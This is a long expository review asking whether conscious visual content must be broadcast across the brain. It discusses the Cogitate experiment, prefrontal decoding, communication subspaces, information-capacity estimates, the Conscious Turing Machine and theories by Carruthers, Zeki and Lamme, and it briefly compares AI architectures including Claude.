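Melanie Boly, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi replied for IIT that the results support the view that posterior cortex is sufficient for consciousness. They attributed the missing synchrony partly to sparse recording, since only 12 electrodes were in V1 or V2 and 472 were in prefrontal cortex. They also accepted that some frontal areas might contribute an abstract or evaluative aspect to the experience of a face. Dehaene objects that any physiologist would expect visual neurons to respond while an image is in view, as they do even under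 anaesthesia. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because it had no condition in which people failed to see the images and did not disable any part of the brain.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) concludes that measurement is a more serious problem than vagueness in the theories. Recordings from single neurons would help, and *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of both theories in monkeys and mice.

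### Single neurons in monkeys

Recordings from monkeys already suggest that prefrontal neurons carry more information than the Cogitate electrodes detected. Kapoor and colleagues (2022) showed monkeys upward motion in one eye and downward motion in the other, and used their eye movements to tell which they were seeing. Some prefrontal neurons fired for upward motion and others for downward. These neurons switched on and off when the monkey's perception changed, although the stimulus stayed the same. In his lecture on reporting, Dehaene estimates that 60–90% of responsive neurons in lateral prefrontal cortex follow perception, compared with about 20% in V1 and V2.

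Bellet and colleagues (2022) showed monkeys ten pictures a second, with no task, and could decode from frontal cortex which of 10 to 15 pictures had appeared, rather than just which of two. In later work with sequences of pictures, they could also decode a picture's place in the sequence and whether the sequence had broken an expected pattern.

Identifying one of 15 equally likely pictures takes almost 4 bits, far more than the Cogitate classifiers recovered from human prefrontal cortex. But it doesn't require a depiction, because prefrontal cortex could have an arbitrary code for each picture and the decoder would work just as well. A better test would be to train a decoder on the curves of some handles and see whether it can recover the curve of a handle on a cup the monkey has never seen. If it can, the code must preserve something about shape.

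Block raises a different objection, which he calls the "bored monkey" problem. A monkey with nothing to do may notice or categorise whatever is in front of it, so prefrontal neurons that represent upward motion may be representing a thought about the motion, not the experience of seeing it. Block argues that fast presentation, which was meant to leave no time for such thoughts, doesn't rule them out, because the brain can continue to process one picture after the next has appeared. Some of the decoded signals also came only 60 milliseconds after the picture, which he thinks is too early for consciousness. He also cites Rowe and colleagues (2024), who found that signals going from visual areas to the front of the brain carried information about stimuli whether or not people were aware of them. Information in prefrontal cortex is therefore not enough to show that the content is conscious.

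### Ignition without a report

Unlike monkeys, people in listening experiments can tell researchers what they were thinking about. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* describes an experiment in which 20 people heard vowels at different volumes against background noise. In one session they identified each vowel and rated how audible it was. In another they heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks.

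To detect ignition without asking for reports, Sergent and colleagues looked at how much brain activity varied from trial to trial. Suppose a sound causes ignition on a proportion *p* of trials. If activity averages *H* on those trials and *L* on the others, and has a standard deviation of *σ* within each group, its standard deviation over all trials is

√(*σ*² + *p*(1 − *p*)(*H* − *L*)²)

With *H* = 10, *L* = 0 and *σ* = 2, the standard deviation is 2 when the sound never causes ignition, 5.4 when it does so half the time, and 2 again when it always does. Activity should therefore vary most near the threshold of hearing. If activity just grew with volume, we would have no reason to expect this peak.

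The peak appeared from about 250 to 300 milliseconds after the sound in both sessions. Without the vowel task, the same networks seemed to be active, except for frontal areas involved in executive functions such as making decisions. This is some of the best evidence that activity spreads even when people aren't asked to report. But Sergent and colleagues trained their classifiers to detect whether a vowel was present, so the peak doesn't show whether these areas carried information about which vowel it was.

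During the session with unrelated tasks, the researchers sometimes asked people what was on their mind. The late activity predicted when they would say "the sound". Block takes this as a sign that the activity may reflect thinking about the sound and not just hearing it. Even at the highest volume, only 33% gave that answer. At some volumes, people could identify about 95% of the vowels when that was their task, but mostly had something else on their minds when it wasn't. They might still have been hearing the sounds in the background, as in Block's example of the pneumatic drill.

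Workspace theorists have also revised their account of ignition because of studies of vision. They once proposed that the P3b, a brain wave that comes roughly 300 milliseconds or more after a stimulus, was a signature of consciousness. Cohen and colleagues (2024) found that the P3b vanished when people saw faces without having to report them, while an earlier response still rose abruptly at the threshold of seeing. In the same lecture, Dehaene previewed early results from Cogitate's second experiment, in which people played a difficult video game while faces and objects appeared. Half a second after an image, they were sometimes asked whether they had seen anything. Seen and unseen images produced different activity from about 200 milliseconds, but the P3b came only after the question. Dehaene now treats the P3b as a sign that people are doing something with a conscious content.

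### How a connection can drop detail

There is also reason to expect detail to disappear on the way to frontal cortex, because one brain area may affect another through only some of its patterns of activity. In 2019, João Semedo and colleagues called this set of patterns a *communication subspace*.

Two neurons are enough to show how this works. Suppose neurons A and B in a visual area respond to a cup, A more strongly when the handle is on the left and B when it is on the right. Both connect equally strongly to a neuron in the next area, which fires at the sum of their rates:

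| Cup | A | B | Receiving neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle on the left | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Handle on the right | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Brighter cup, handle on the left | 45 | 15 | 60 |

An experimenter who records from A and B can tell which side the handle is on, but the receiving neuron fires at 40 either way. It does respond to the brighter cup, because its rate depends on the sum of A's and B's rates and not on their difference. Adding more receiving neurons won't convey the handle's side if they all depend on the same sum.

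In a larger network, let **x** be the list of firing rates in the first area and *W* the matrix of connections to the next. The input to the next area is *W***x**, so a change **d** in the first area has no effect on the next if *W***d** = 0. If 30 neurons influence the next area through only three independent sums, their activity can change in 27 independent ways without affecting that area.

Real areas behave somewhat like this. *Estimating null and potent modes of feedforward communication* analyses recordings from 111 neurons in V1 and 37 in V2 in anaesthetised primates shown striped patterns. It removes the average response to the stimulus, then measures how well the remaining fluctuations in one group of V1 neurons predict those in V2 or in another group of V1 neurons. Predicting V2 takes fewer dimensions than predicting other V1 neurons, according to *Hierarchical neural circuit theory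 of normalization and inter-areal communication* (2026), which reproduces the main experimental findings in a model. *Distributed and dynamical communication* notes that researchers have observed such subspaces in various cortical areas.

These findings show that V1 does not simply copy its activity into V2. A particular feature, such as which side a handle is on, might still reach V2, because the patterns that represent it might be among those that get through. The recordings also cover only one step, between neighbouring areas. But if content reaches prefrontal cortex through a chain of such steps, a detail lost at one step can't reappear later unless it travels by another route.

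The brain may also be able to change what gets through. *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating* models how signals about the current task could do this in rats by altering how strongly neurons in auditory cortex respond. In the cup example, suppose attention doubles neuron A's response. The receiving neuron then fires at 70 for a handle on the left and 50 for one on the right, so its firing rate now carries information about the handle. But that rate alone doesn't distinguish a change in the handle's position from a change in brightness.

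In *Dynamic causal communication channels between neocortical areas*, Javadzadeh and Hofer (2022) briefly silenced either V1 or a higher visual area in mice while recording from the other. The set of affected neurons changed within a tenth of a second. Different details might therefore pass between areas at different moments, even if few can pass at once. Semedo, Jasper and colleagues (2022) found in *Feedforward and feedback interactions between visual cortical areas* that signals travelling in opposite directions need not use the same patterns. A frontal area that sends a signal back to visual cortex would therefore not simply be returning the pattern it received.

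### Regions that gather and regions that broadcast

The Cogitate experiment and the recordings from monkeys concentrate on prefrontal cortex. *A synergistic workspace for human consciousness revealed by Integrated Information Decomposition* (Luppi, Mediano and colleagues, 2024) covers the whole brain and divides the workspace into *gateways*, which gather information from specialised areas, and *broadcasters*, which send it back out.

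Luppi and colleagues distinguish these by the kind of information that pairs of brain regions share. Information is *redundant* if either source provides it alone, and *synergistic* if it takes both together. For example, a person can still see most of a scene with one eye closed, so that information is redundant between the eyes. Information about depth that comes from comparing the two eyes' views is synergistic, because it requires both eyes. To apply this distinction to brain regions, they test how the past activity of two regions, separately and together, predicts their future activity.

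They define the workspace as the regions with the most synergy. Gateways are the workspace regions whose synergistic interactions extend to many different networks, and broadcasters are those whose redundant interactions do. The *participation coefficient* measures this variety:

*P* = 1 − Σ (*k*ₘ / *k*)²

Here *k* is the total strength of a region's interactions, *k*ₘ is the strength of its interactions with network *m*, and the sum runs over all the networks. A region that interacts with only one network scores 0, and one that interacts equally with four scores 0.75.

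In fMRI scans of 100 people at rest, gateways were mostly in the default mode network, a set of areas that tends to be active when people are not concentrating on the outside world. Broadcasters were mostly in the executive control network, especially lateral prefrontal cortex, where workspace theorists expect them. The workspace integrated less information in 15 volunteers under the anaesthetic propofol and in 22 patients with disorders of consciousness after brain injury, and in both groups integration recovered when consciousness did.

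The results link the state of being conscious to how brain regions work together, but they provide little evidence about conscious *content*, because nobody showed the participants an object such as a cup or tried to decode one from their brain activity. We would expect redundancy in lateral prefrontal cortex if that region broadcasts information. But redundancy doesn't show that it does, because a common source driving many regions would also make the same information available in all of them.

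### Which kinds of spread the data support

There is strong evidence that *activity* spreads well beyond visual cortex during conscious perception, though how much depends on what the person has to do. "Whole brain" can't mean every cell here, because, as Dehaene remarks, activity everywhere at once would be an epileptic seizure.

*Spread of information* also has good support, but in people the evidence is mainly for coarse features. Information about an image's category reaches frontal cortex even when the category is irrelevant to the task. Single neurons in monkeys carry information about the direction of motion and the identity of familiar pictures, and similar recordings in people might reveal more detail than Cogitate found. It remains uncertain how much of this information is part of seeing and how much is part of thinking about what one sees.

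There is no comparable evidence of *copying*. Even if researchers could decode a cup's colour, orientation and identity from prefrontal cortex, they would still have to show that the same code preserves how the cup's parts fit together. The results so far are at least as consistent with prefrontal cortex holding a label or a short list of features as with it holding a second picture.

*Availability* is harder to judge from recordings, but behaviour provides some evidence. People can usually say which way a face is pointing while looking at it, so the information must be available to speech, whether or not prefrontal cortex has a copy. Block suggests that prefrontal cortex might instead hold a *pointer*, which gives the location of detailed content elsewhere, as a library catalogue gives the location of a book. The brain could then use the pointer to retrieve the detail from visual cortex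 for speech or planning. Block also considers a mixed arrangement, in which prefrontal cortex represents that something is red or rectangular and points to visual cortex for the exact shade or shape.

The mixed arrangement would explain why Cogitate found information about category in prefrontal cortex but little sign of orientation or identity. It would also let a person use a depiction that never leaves visual cortex. But it is still a proposal about what prefrontal activity might be doing, and Block lists as an open question how to find such pointers in the brain.

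## What a broadcast of depicted content requires

If prefrontal cortex holds only a category and a pointer, very little of the depiction of a cup spreads beyond visual cortex. A brain or machine would have to do much more to broadcast the depiction itself, and comparing the five models with evidence from human brains gives some idea of what that would involve.

| Case | What is represented | What spreads | Format | Fidelity | Mechanism |
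|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander's kernel | The scene around the organism | Likenesses of the scene, but only between perception and memory | Locked, picture-like patterns | High for learned scenes; new ones may turn into familiar ones | Re-entry |
| Dehaene and Changeux's simulations | Which word, colour or target is present | Sustained activity in several areas | Which population is active | One or two bits; the strength of the stimulus is lost | Ignition |
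| Shanahan's networks | Camera images, or arbitrary patterns of cells | Nearly the same pattern in each area | An image, or a set of active neurons | High, but the robot favours learned images and the spiking networks lose parts | Matching connections |
| Global latent workspaces | Simple scenes and their descriptions | A short vector, translated for each module | About ten numbers | Enough to redraw simple shapes | Trained encoders and decoders |
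| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Concepts in a text | Vectors that many circuits read | Word-like | Labels get through; pictorial detail is untested | Residual stream and attention heads |
| Human brain | Detailed scenes in visual cortex | Activity, and at least the category of an image | Unknown | No clear sign of orientation or identity in human prefrontal recordings | Long-range connections that may pass only some patterns |

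No model in the table combines a detailed, locked depiction with many receivers that can use it. Aleksander's kernel has such a depiction but passes it only to memory. Shanahan's robot sends a picture to three areas, but it isn't locked.

The comparison in the table suggests seven requirements, which are inferred rather than taken from either author. The system must select one depiction, have enough capacity for it, and send it in a format that the receivers can read. The broadcast must preserve the depiction's spatial relations and its tie to gaze and body. The content must last long enough for the receivers to use it, and return connections must run to the areas that depict. Aleksander argues for the tie to gaze and body (locking) and Dehaene for selection, but neither claims that a system must meet all seven requirements to be conscious.

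### Selecting one depiction

If a workspace receives a map of the red cup and a map of a remembered vase at the same time, and its cells add the two maps together, the result depicts neither object. The workspace could have separate cells for each map, but every additional map would then need another full set of connections, so selecting one map takes fewer connections.

Most of the cases select among contents to some extent. Inhibition selects one pattern in Dehaene's and Shanahan's networks, and Dehaene and Naccache describe the human workspace as a bottleneck that limits attention to one representation at a time. The memory module in Aleksander's kernel processes one imagined action at a time. Selection is less strict in Claude, whose J-space can hold two unrelated themes at once. A latent workspace that gives conflicting inputs equal weight blends them into an object that matches neither,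 so it doesn't select at all.

Visual cortex poses a harder problem, because separate areas depict colour, shape and motion, and they all have to select the same object. If a red cup wins in the colour area while a running cat wins in the motion area, the receivers will represent a single object that is red and running. The macaque model avoids this because its wiring links matching populations in advance. Locking might solve the problem more flexibly, since a signal that amplified every cell locked to one place would pick out the colour, shape and motion of whatever was there.

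### Capacity

A map of 100 by 100 cells, each with 8 possible levels of activity, can carry up to 30,000 bits, since each cell can carry log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A label chosen from a set of 1,000 carries log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits.

Real maps carry much less information than the maximum because neighbouring cells tend to be alike. Suppose the level changes at most four times along each row, as it might for a plain cup on a plain table. Each row then needs 3 bits for its starting level and, for each change, 7 bits for the position and 3 bits for the new level. That makes 43 bits a row, or 4,300 for the map. Photographs are less simple. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that the PNG format shrinks patches of photographs to 58.5% of their original size and a language model shrinks them to 43.4%. Systems that rebuild a realistic image from a caption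 and a little extra data can use as little as 0.003 bits per pixel, which would be 30 bits for the whole map, but they have to invent most of the detail.

The simulated workspaces have far less capacity than the full map. In Connor and Shanahan's spiking network, a pattern is a choice of 37 loops out of about 256, which allows roughly 150 bits before any loops fall silent. Shanahan's earlier robot broadcasts whole images, but if its workspace can settle only into images of the three cylinders, each broadcast conveys only which of the three is shown, or about 1.6 bits. A picture format therefore doesn't guarantee that a broadcast carries as much information as a picture could.

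It is harder to say how much the human brain could broadcast. The best-known estimates concern how quickly people can use information. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate about 10 bits a second for a wide range of tasks. An advanced typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the surrounding text makes it so predictable. The measure ignores anything that doesn't affect the outcome of the task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) gives the example of pressing a key slightly harder, which doesn't change the text. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain people were about what they would see and how long they saw it. They estimated the capacity of cognitive control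 at 3 to 4 bits a second.

At these rates, it would take a long time to convey a full map:

| Process | Bits per second | Time for 30,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive control | 3–4 | 2–3 hours |
| Typing English | 10 | 50 minutes |
| Memorising the order of a pack of cards, at world-record speed | 18 | 28 minutes |
| Speaking | 39 | 13 minutes |
| One optic nerve, at most | 100 million | 0.3 milliseconds |

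So nobody could report a whole depiction while looking at it, but the brain might still broadcast one. Each receiver could get all 30,000 bits and use only ten. Sperling's experiment gives a small example of the gap between what people can retrieve and what they report. If each character was one of 26 letters, people asked for everything reported about 21 bits, although about 47 must have been retrievable. This doesn't show that the brain had broadcast all 47, since Shanahan thinks they were held in an unconscious buffer.

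Like Baars, Zheng and Meister think that people pick up the detail in a scene by moving their eyes. They call the impression of rich detail everywhere an illusion, because people see little colour or fine detail away from the centre of gaze. A report from 1970 seems to conflict with their estimate of 10 bits a second. It describes a person who studied a pattern of 100 by 100 random dots with one eye for two minutes, and on a later day could fuse the remembered pattern with one shown to the other eye. Random dots have no redundancy, so this would require taking in 10,000 bits in 120 seconds, or 83 bits a second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because no later reports supported it.

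At the other extreme, *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) estimates that a single moment of experience takes about 200,000 bits to specify. The paper bases this estimate, which it calls conservative, on the smallest differences people can detect. But someone who can detect a slight change of shade at any one place, when tested there, may not be conscious of the exact shade at every place at once. Adding up the thresholds therefore gives the number of bits available, which may far exceed the number the brain broadcasts at any moment.

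Xie and Alanwar cite an objection by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the low estimate of 10 bits applies to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which handles much more information. A broadcast that helped to guide a hand round the handle might therefore need more capacity than one that only supplied the word "cup".

### Format, layout and position

A receiver could get all 30,000 bits and still be unable to use them if its cells responded to the wrong combinations. Shanahan's networks avoid this with matching areas, and the latent workspaces avoid it with trained decoders. Claude's circuits share a set of vectors, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests this is useful because the model can write a result once and many processes can read it. Aleksander's kernel only partly meets the requirement, because its emotion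 and action modules can't read the picture. In the human brain, evidence on communication subspaces suggests that even a neighbouring area receives only some of the patterns in visual cortex.

A broadcast can preserve spatial relations without a map. Suppose the rim of the cup is centred at column 30 and the handle at column 22. A receiver that gets these two numbers can work out that the handle is 8 cells to the left of the rim. It could do the same from a shuffled map if it had learned where each cell belongs. But it couldn't recover the relation from the list "rim, handle, left", because the list would be the same if the rim were to the left of the handle.

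Aleksander's perception and memory modules keep these relations, and so do the images in Shanahan's robot. Latent workspaces can keep the position and size of a simple shape well enough to redraw it. Dehaene's simulations have no layout to preserve, and researchers haven't shown that Claude's J-space or human prefrontal cortex preserves one. *How the (Tensor-) Brain uses Embeddings and Embodiment to Encode Senses and Symbols* (Tresp and Li, 2024) describes a model that represents some relations with symbols instead. The model marks regions of a photograph, labels one "dog" and another "bench", and produces the statement that the dog is sitting on the bench, but this statement doesn't record how the dog is holding its head.

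A broadcast can preserve the tie to gaze and body in two ways. The system can broadcast activity that is already locked, or it can send the pattern relative to gaze along with a separate signal for gaze direction, so that each receiver can combine them. Separate signals require careful timing. When the eyes point to 10 degrees, the plate at 13 degrees is 3 degrees to the right of gaze. If the "3" reaches a receiver after the eyes have moved to 15, and the receiver adds the new gaze direction, it will place the plate at 18 degrees.

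Among the models, only Aleksander's networks are meant to have this tie, and the Cogitate experiment didn't test for it in people.

Some processes may not need the broadcast to locate things. Dehaene and Naccache cite evidence that some visual illusions change what people see and report without necessarily changing their movements. If the hand gets its spatial information by another route, the tie matters mainly for processes without one, such as remembering or describing where the cup was.

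### Holding the content and sending signals back

Dehaene and Naccache offer some evidence about how long content has to last. An animal can learn unconsciously that one stimulus predicts another if the two overlap in time. They argue that when a gap of one or two seconds separates the stimuli, learning requires conscious access, because the animal must keep the first stimulus active until the second arrives. In the Cogitate experiment, however, the prefrontal recordings carried information about an image's category for less than half a second. Either something else must hold the content for longer, or the prefrontal neurons must hold it in a form that the recordings missed.

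In these models, holding content conflicts with preserving its detail. Aleksander's loops and Dehaene's ignited populations can hold a pattern for as long as necessary, but only one that their connections already support. Connor and Shanahan's network can hold a new pattern but loses most of it once the source stops repeating it. Claude avoids the conflict by attending to earlier tokens, which don't change. Most of the latent workspaces compute a vector and pass it on, but the counting workspace carries its running total from step to step.

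Return connections can help a depiction last. Dehaene and Naccache describe ignition as also amplifying the circuits that first extracted the information. Feedback has a similar effect in the blink model. Aleksander's networks and the latent workspaces also have connections back to the source of the content, but Claude has none within a single pass.

Feedback can also distort a depiction. In Tresp and Li's model, an active label sends a learned pattern back to the workspace, which then influences early visual processing. The model learns this pattern from many examples, so feedback from "cup" would presumably favour a typical cup unless current input corrected it. A system can also broadcast without return connections, as a television station does, and needs them only if receivers have to request detail.

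### Three designs

A system could copy the whole depiction to every receiver, broadcast a summary, or broadcast a pointer that lets receivers query the depicting area. The figures below assume 100 receivers and the uncompressed 30,000-bit map.

Copying takes 3 million bits every time the depiction changes. With one fibre for each of the 10,000 cells, it also takes a million fibres, as many as in an optic nerve. Xie and Alanwar cite estimates that communication between neurons in human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation, and that a fibre's volume and energy use rise with the square of its transmission rate. Two fibres at half speed would use half as much volume and energy as one at full speed, but would need more connections. Each receiver of a copy would also need its own machinery for finding the handle in the picture, which would duplicate much of what visual cortex does.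 But it would have all the detail immediately, including any that nobody expected it to need, and would keep that detail if the original disappeared.

A summary such as "cup, red, left" takes about 30 bits to send to one receiver, or 3,000 to send to all of them. The sender has to select what to include without information about what each receiver needs, and a receiver that needs the curve of the handle can't get it from the summary. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index into a table that speaker and listener share, so the listener supplies the content. They describe an experiment in which people all saw the same drawing of two circles joined by a bar and later redrew it as eyeglasses or as a dumbbell, depending on the label they had been given.

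A system can improve a summary by fitting it to the task. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude treats parts of speech much as it treats line widths. The label "adjective" entered the J-space only when a question required it, but it entered while Claude was still reading the passage. Fitting the summary to the task works well for a question asked in advance, but not for one that comes up after the detail is gone.

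With a pointer, each receiver gets only the location of the cup on the map, which takes 14 bits. Suppose five receivers need more and each requests a patch of 20 by 20 cells. Each request takes another 14 bits and each reply takes 1,200, so the total is about 7,500 bits, a four-hundredth of what copying takes. If all 100 receivers requested the whole map, using the pointer would take slightly more bits than copying.

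However, queries take time, and they fail if the depiction fades before they arrive. Two receivers may need different parts of the scene amplified, so the depicting area may have to respond to them one at a time. Its responses must also be in a format the receivers can use, so a pointer reduces translation but doesn't eliminate it.

A pointer that gives a place relative to the head, such as 13 degrees to the right, carries part of the tie to the body, an advantage particularly relevant to Aleksander's theory. The receivers can use it to reach or look even if they never retrieve the picture. Looking also retrieves detail, but from the world instead of the map. This could explain the illusion Zheng and Meister describe, in which a scene seems detailed everywhere, because the brain can retrieve almost any detail within a fraction of a second.

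### The Conscious Turing Machine

The theoretical computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum have proposed a Conscious Turing Machine, whose broadcasts combine a summary with pointers (Blum and Blum, 2024, *AI Consciousness is Inevitable*). They base it partly on Baars's workspace but don't intend it as a model of the brain.

The machine has 2²⁴ processors, or about 17 million. At every tick of its clock, each processor submits a *chunk* of information to a knockout competition:

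(address, time, gist, value; auxiliary information)

A chunk's address identifies its processor, its gist is the content, and its value indicates how important or urgent the message is, with a negative value for something bad. Chunks compete in pairs, and after 24 rounds the winner enters a short-term memory that can hold only one chunk. One tick later, every processor receives it. At ten ticks a second, the competition takes 2.4 seconds. Each round is partly random, so that a chunk's overall probability of winning is proportional to a number usually based on its value, regardless of where its processor sits.

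The machine expresses gists in Brainish, an inner language it develops for itself. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Consciousness* (2020), the Blums describe Brainish as the language of inner speech, inner vision and inner sensations, and as much richer than English. *A Theory of Consciousness from a Theoretical Computer Science Perspective* (2021) adds that a gist can hold the essence of a scene. If it can, Brainish would be a good candidate for broadcasting a depiction.

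The formal definition is more restrictive. A Brainish word is a pair, (*p*, *t*), that points to the chunk that processor *p* made at time *t*. A gist has at most eight words. Suppose (5, 900) has come to mean "red" and (8, 2000) "cup". If processor 12 broadcasts a gist made of these two words at time 5000, the new word (12, 5000) means "red cup". Every processor stores every broadcast, so any of them can *unpack* the word by looking up its own copy.

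This solves the format problem, because all the processors have the same dictionary. It also makes a broadcast compact. With a lifetime of 2³⁴ ticks, each word needs 24 bits for the processor number and 34 for the time, so a full gist of eight words takes 8 × 58 = 464 bits. Each word can point to a gist of eight more, so five levels of unpacking could yield 8⁵ = 32,768 words, more than three for each cell of the map. But the machine can refer only to what it has broadcast before. Spelling out a completely new map of 30,000 bits would take at least 65 gists, or about eight seconds at 8 ticks a second.

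Storing so many copies of the dictionary also takes a lot of memory. If every gist were full, a lifetime of gists would take up about a terabyte in each processor, or 17 million terabytes in all. Zheng and Meister estimate that 50 terabytes would be enough to specify the strength of every synapse in a human brain. The Blums' machine can have as much memory as its builders give it, but a brain couldn't store enough to broadcast in this way.

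It is also unclear where the picture is. Unpacking a word leads to other words, and eventually to primal words, whose chunks have an empty gist. Such a chunk records which processor sent it, when, how good or bad things were, and some information about the competition, but nothing about shape. The Blums fill this gap with an axiom that unpacking a chunk evokes a unique experience in the machine. A gist is also just a collection of words with no fixed grammar, so it can express a relation like "left of" only if the machine builds suitable words for it. The machine learns which parts of the world are its own body, for instance by moving a leg in its model of the world and checking that the real leg moves, but the definition of Brainish doesn't tie any word to the direction of gaze.

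In *Brainish* (2022), Paul Liang develops a version of the language with encoders for each sense, a shared space and decoders. Blum and Blum note that it differs from their formal Brainish. Liang's version is close to the global latent workspace, and it could carry as much pictorial detail as its training preserved.

The Blums' machine might also retrieve detail in another way. A Brainish word names the processor that made the chunk, and the machine creates a direct link between two processors when it broadcasts their chunks one after the other. A motor processor with such a link could get the current curve of the handle from the visual processor instead of looking up an old broadcast. The Blums don't define unpacking this way, and they classify communication over links as unconscious. On their account, the curve could guide the hand without the machine being conscious of it, unless the curve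 itself won the competition.

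## Whether content must be broadcast to be conscious

Many neuroscientists and philosophers would disagree with the Blums that content must be broadcast to be conscious. If visual cortex can produce experience by itself, a depiction of the cup could be conscious where it forms, and broadcasting it would matter only for reporting and acting on it.

### Broadcast as the whole of consciousness

Workspace theorists mostly compare trials on which people notice a stimulus with trials on which they miss the same stimulus. These comparisons show what accompanies experience, but saying what experience *is* requires a further claim. Dehaene and Naccache make that claim outright when they say that being conscious of information is "nothing more, nothing less" than its entry into the workspace.

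Butlin and colleagues are uncertain whether content must be broadcast to be conscious, but they set out an argument that it must. When people introspect, they seem to be immediately aware of their experiences, to be the subject of them, and to encounter them as one stream. Experience might seem to have these features because information is available to reasoning, planning and speech. If this availability explains all of them, the term "phenomenal consciousness" may have nothing left to refer to.

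Eric Schwitzgebel objects in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?* that information can have wide influence without being conscious. For example, a speaker's goal of impressing their colleagues may affect much of what they do during a talk without being on their mind from moment to moment. A workspace theorist could reply that a content also has to be available to introspection. But people may not be able to introspect everything that is otherwise widely available. If so, the theorist has to either accept conscious states that people can't introspect or define the workspace by introspection. Schwitzgebel points out that the second option means adopting a rival theory, on which a state is conscious because the person represents themselves as being in it.

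### Broadcasting fine-grained content

Unlike most workspace theorists, the philosopher Peter Carruthers says how detailed conscious content must be. In *2. The Global Workspace* (2020), he equates phenomenal consciousness with globally broadcast *nonconceptual* content. A concept, in his sense, is a "chunky" representation of a category, such as *cup*, around which a person can collect information. Nonconceptual content is fine-grained, like the exact shade of the cup or the curve of its handle. The brain can bind a concept into a perception and broadcast the two together, but Carruthers thinks only the fine-grained part makes up what the experience is like.

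For example, when someone says "You are welcome in my home", the listener's brain broadcasts the meaning along with the accent, timbre and loudness. On Carruthers's view, the meaning can affect the experience only by causing other changes in it. A reader of his post objected that immediately understanding a sentence seems to be part of the experience, so hearing a language you know would differ from hearing an unknown one in more than the sounds. Carruthers could reply that understanding changes how the sounds seem, for instance by dividing them into words, but it is hard to tell by introspection whether this accounts for the whole difference.

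Carruthers admits that, strictly speaking, the experiments show only the correlates of consciousness. He thinks anyone with principled reasons to reject non-physical qualities of experience may take the further step by default. He adds that the theory can explain why consciousness puzzles us. States in the workspace are available to the systems we use to reflect and introspect, so those are the states we puzzle over.

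Of these philosophers, Carruthers comes closest to proposing a broadcast of depicted content. Depictions contain details such as a shade or a curve, although he defines the content by how fine-grained it is, not by any tie to the muscles. His view also fits the Cogitate results worst. The prefrontal recordings carried information about categories, which on his view contribute nothing directly to experience, but showed no clear sign of a face's orientation, which presumably does contribute.

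He could reply that the fine-grained content stays in visual cortex and is available from there, in which case "broadcast" has to mean availability. Or he could reply that prefrontal cortex holds the same content in a different code that the recordings missed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also find a different code more plausible than a neuron-for-neuron copy. But this only shows that a workspace could represent the curve of the handle without copying visual cortex, and researchers would still have to find the curve there.

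### Separate consciousnesses for colour and motion

Semir Zeki thinks that activity in a specialised visual area can become conscious there, without first being combined with the rest of the scene. His main evidence comes from experiments that he reviews in *A massively asynchronous, parallel brain* (Zeki, 2015). People saw a colour alternating rapidly between red and green on one half of a screen, and a checkerboard pattern alternating between moving up and moving down on the other. They had to say which colour went with which direction, while the experimenters varied how far the two cycles were out of step. Their pairings deviated systematically from what was on the screen, by an amount that implied they perceived colour about 80 milliseconds before motion. In similar experiments, people perceived colour about 40 milliseconds before the orientation of a shape.

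Suppose a pattern changes from red and rising to green and falling. If the viewer becomes conscious of its colour 80 milliseconds before its motion, they will briefly see a green, rising pattern, which was never on the screen. A system that assembled the whole scene before making any of it conscious could avoid this mistake by waiting for the slowest attribute. Zeki concludes that the brain has no such system and binds the attributes together only after people have perceived them, somewhere outside the visual areas.

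The asynchrony varies with the stimulus, as expected if it came from differences in processing time. People show no asynchrony when they pair up–down motion with left–right motion. But when they pair up–down motion with motion that alternates between up and right, they perceive the up–right motion first, probably because opposite directions inhibit each other more strongly in the motion area, V5. Lo and Zeki (2014), in *Perceptual asynchrony for motion*, suggest that even groups of cells that all process motion might become conscious at different times.

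These experiments measure only relative times. Zeki notes that nobody has measured the time between the appearance of a stimulus and awareness of it. A workspace theorist can therefore accept the result and say that the brain broadcasts the colour 80 milliseconds before the motion. The asynchrony is a problem for a theory in which the workspace broadcasts the finished scene all at once, but not for one in which it updates its content piece by piece. There is also some disagreement about whether the asynchrony appears when people judge which of two changes came first. Zeki replies that if the asynchrony depends on the task, the mechanisms behind the different tasks must take different times.

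Another objection is that the attributes may not be separate in experience. *Roles of contour and surface processing in microgenesis of object perception* argues that nobody is conscious of a form without some surface quality, such as colour, filling it in, even if the colour is the wrong one. The paper accepts that people can be conscious of a diffuse colour without any form. If this is right, colour might have a consciousness of its own, but form could not.

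### Recurrent processing

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme also thinks sensory areas can produce experience without broadcasting, but only if later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. He calls this recurrent processing and contrasts it with the *feedforward sweep*, the first wave of activity that a stimulus sends up through the visual areas.

*A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* summarises his evidence. If a second stimulus follows the first after about 40 milliseconds, the first still causes a feedforward sweep, but the second suppresses the first's recurrent processing, and people don't see the first stimulus. Another experiment presented a red face on a green background to one eye and a green face on a red background to the other. Both images caused a feedforward sweep, but people saw only the one that underwent recurrent processing. According to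 *General and specific consciousness*, magnetic pulses that disrupt recurrent processing also leave people unable to report seeing anything, and anaesthetised animals lose recurrent processing but keep feedforward processing.

This is good evidence that recurrence is necessary for seeing, but workspace theorists can agree with that. In the blink simulation, a target that gets no feedback from higher levels never ignites. Anything that stops feedback between visual areas will usually also stop a content from reaching the workspace, so these experiments can't show which loss prevents seeing. Lamme and Dehaene disagree only about cases in which signals circulate within visual and temporal cortex and go no further. *Are There Multiple Visual Short-Term Memory Stores?* asks whether people would then have an experience they couldn't report or no experience at all. Asking them can't settle this,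 since they would report nothing in either case.

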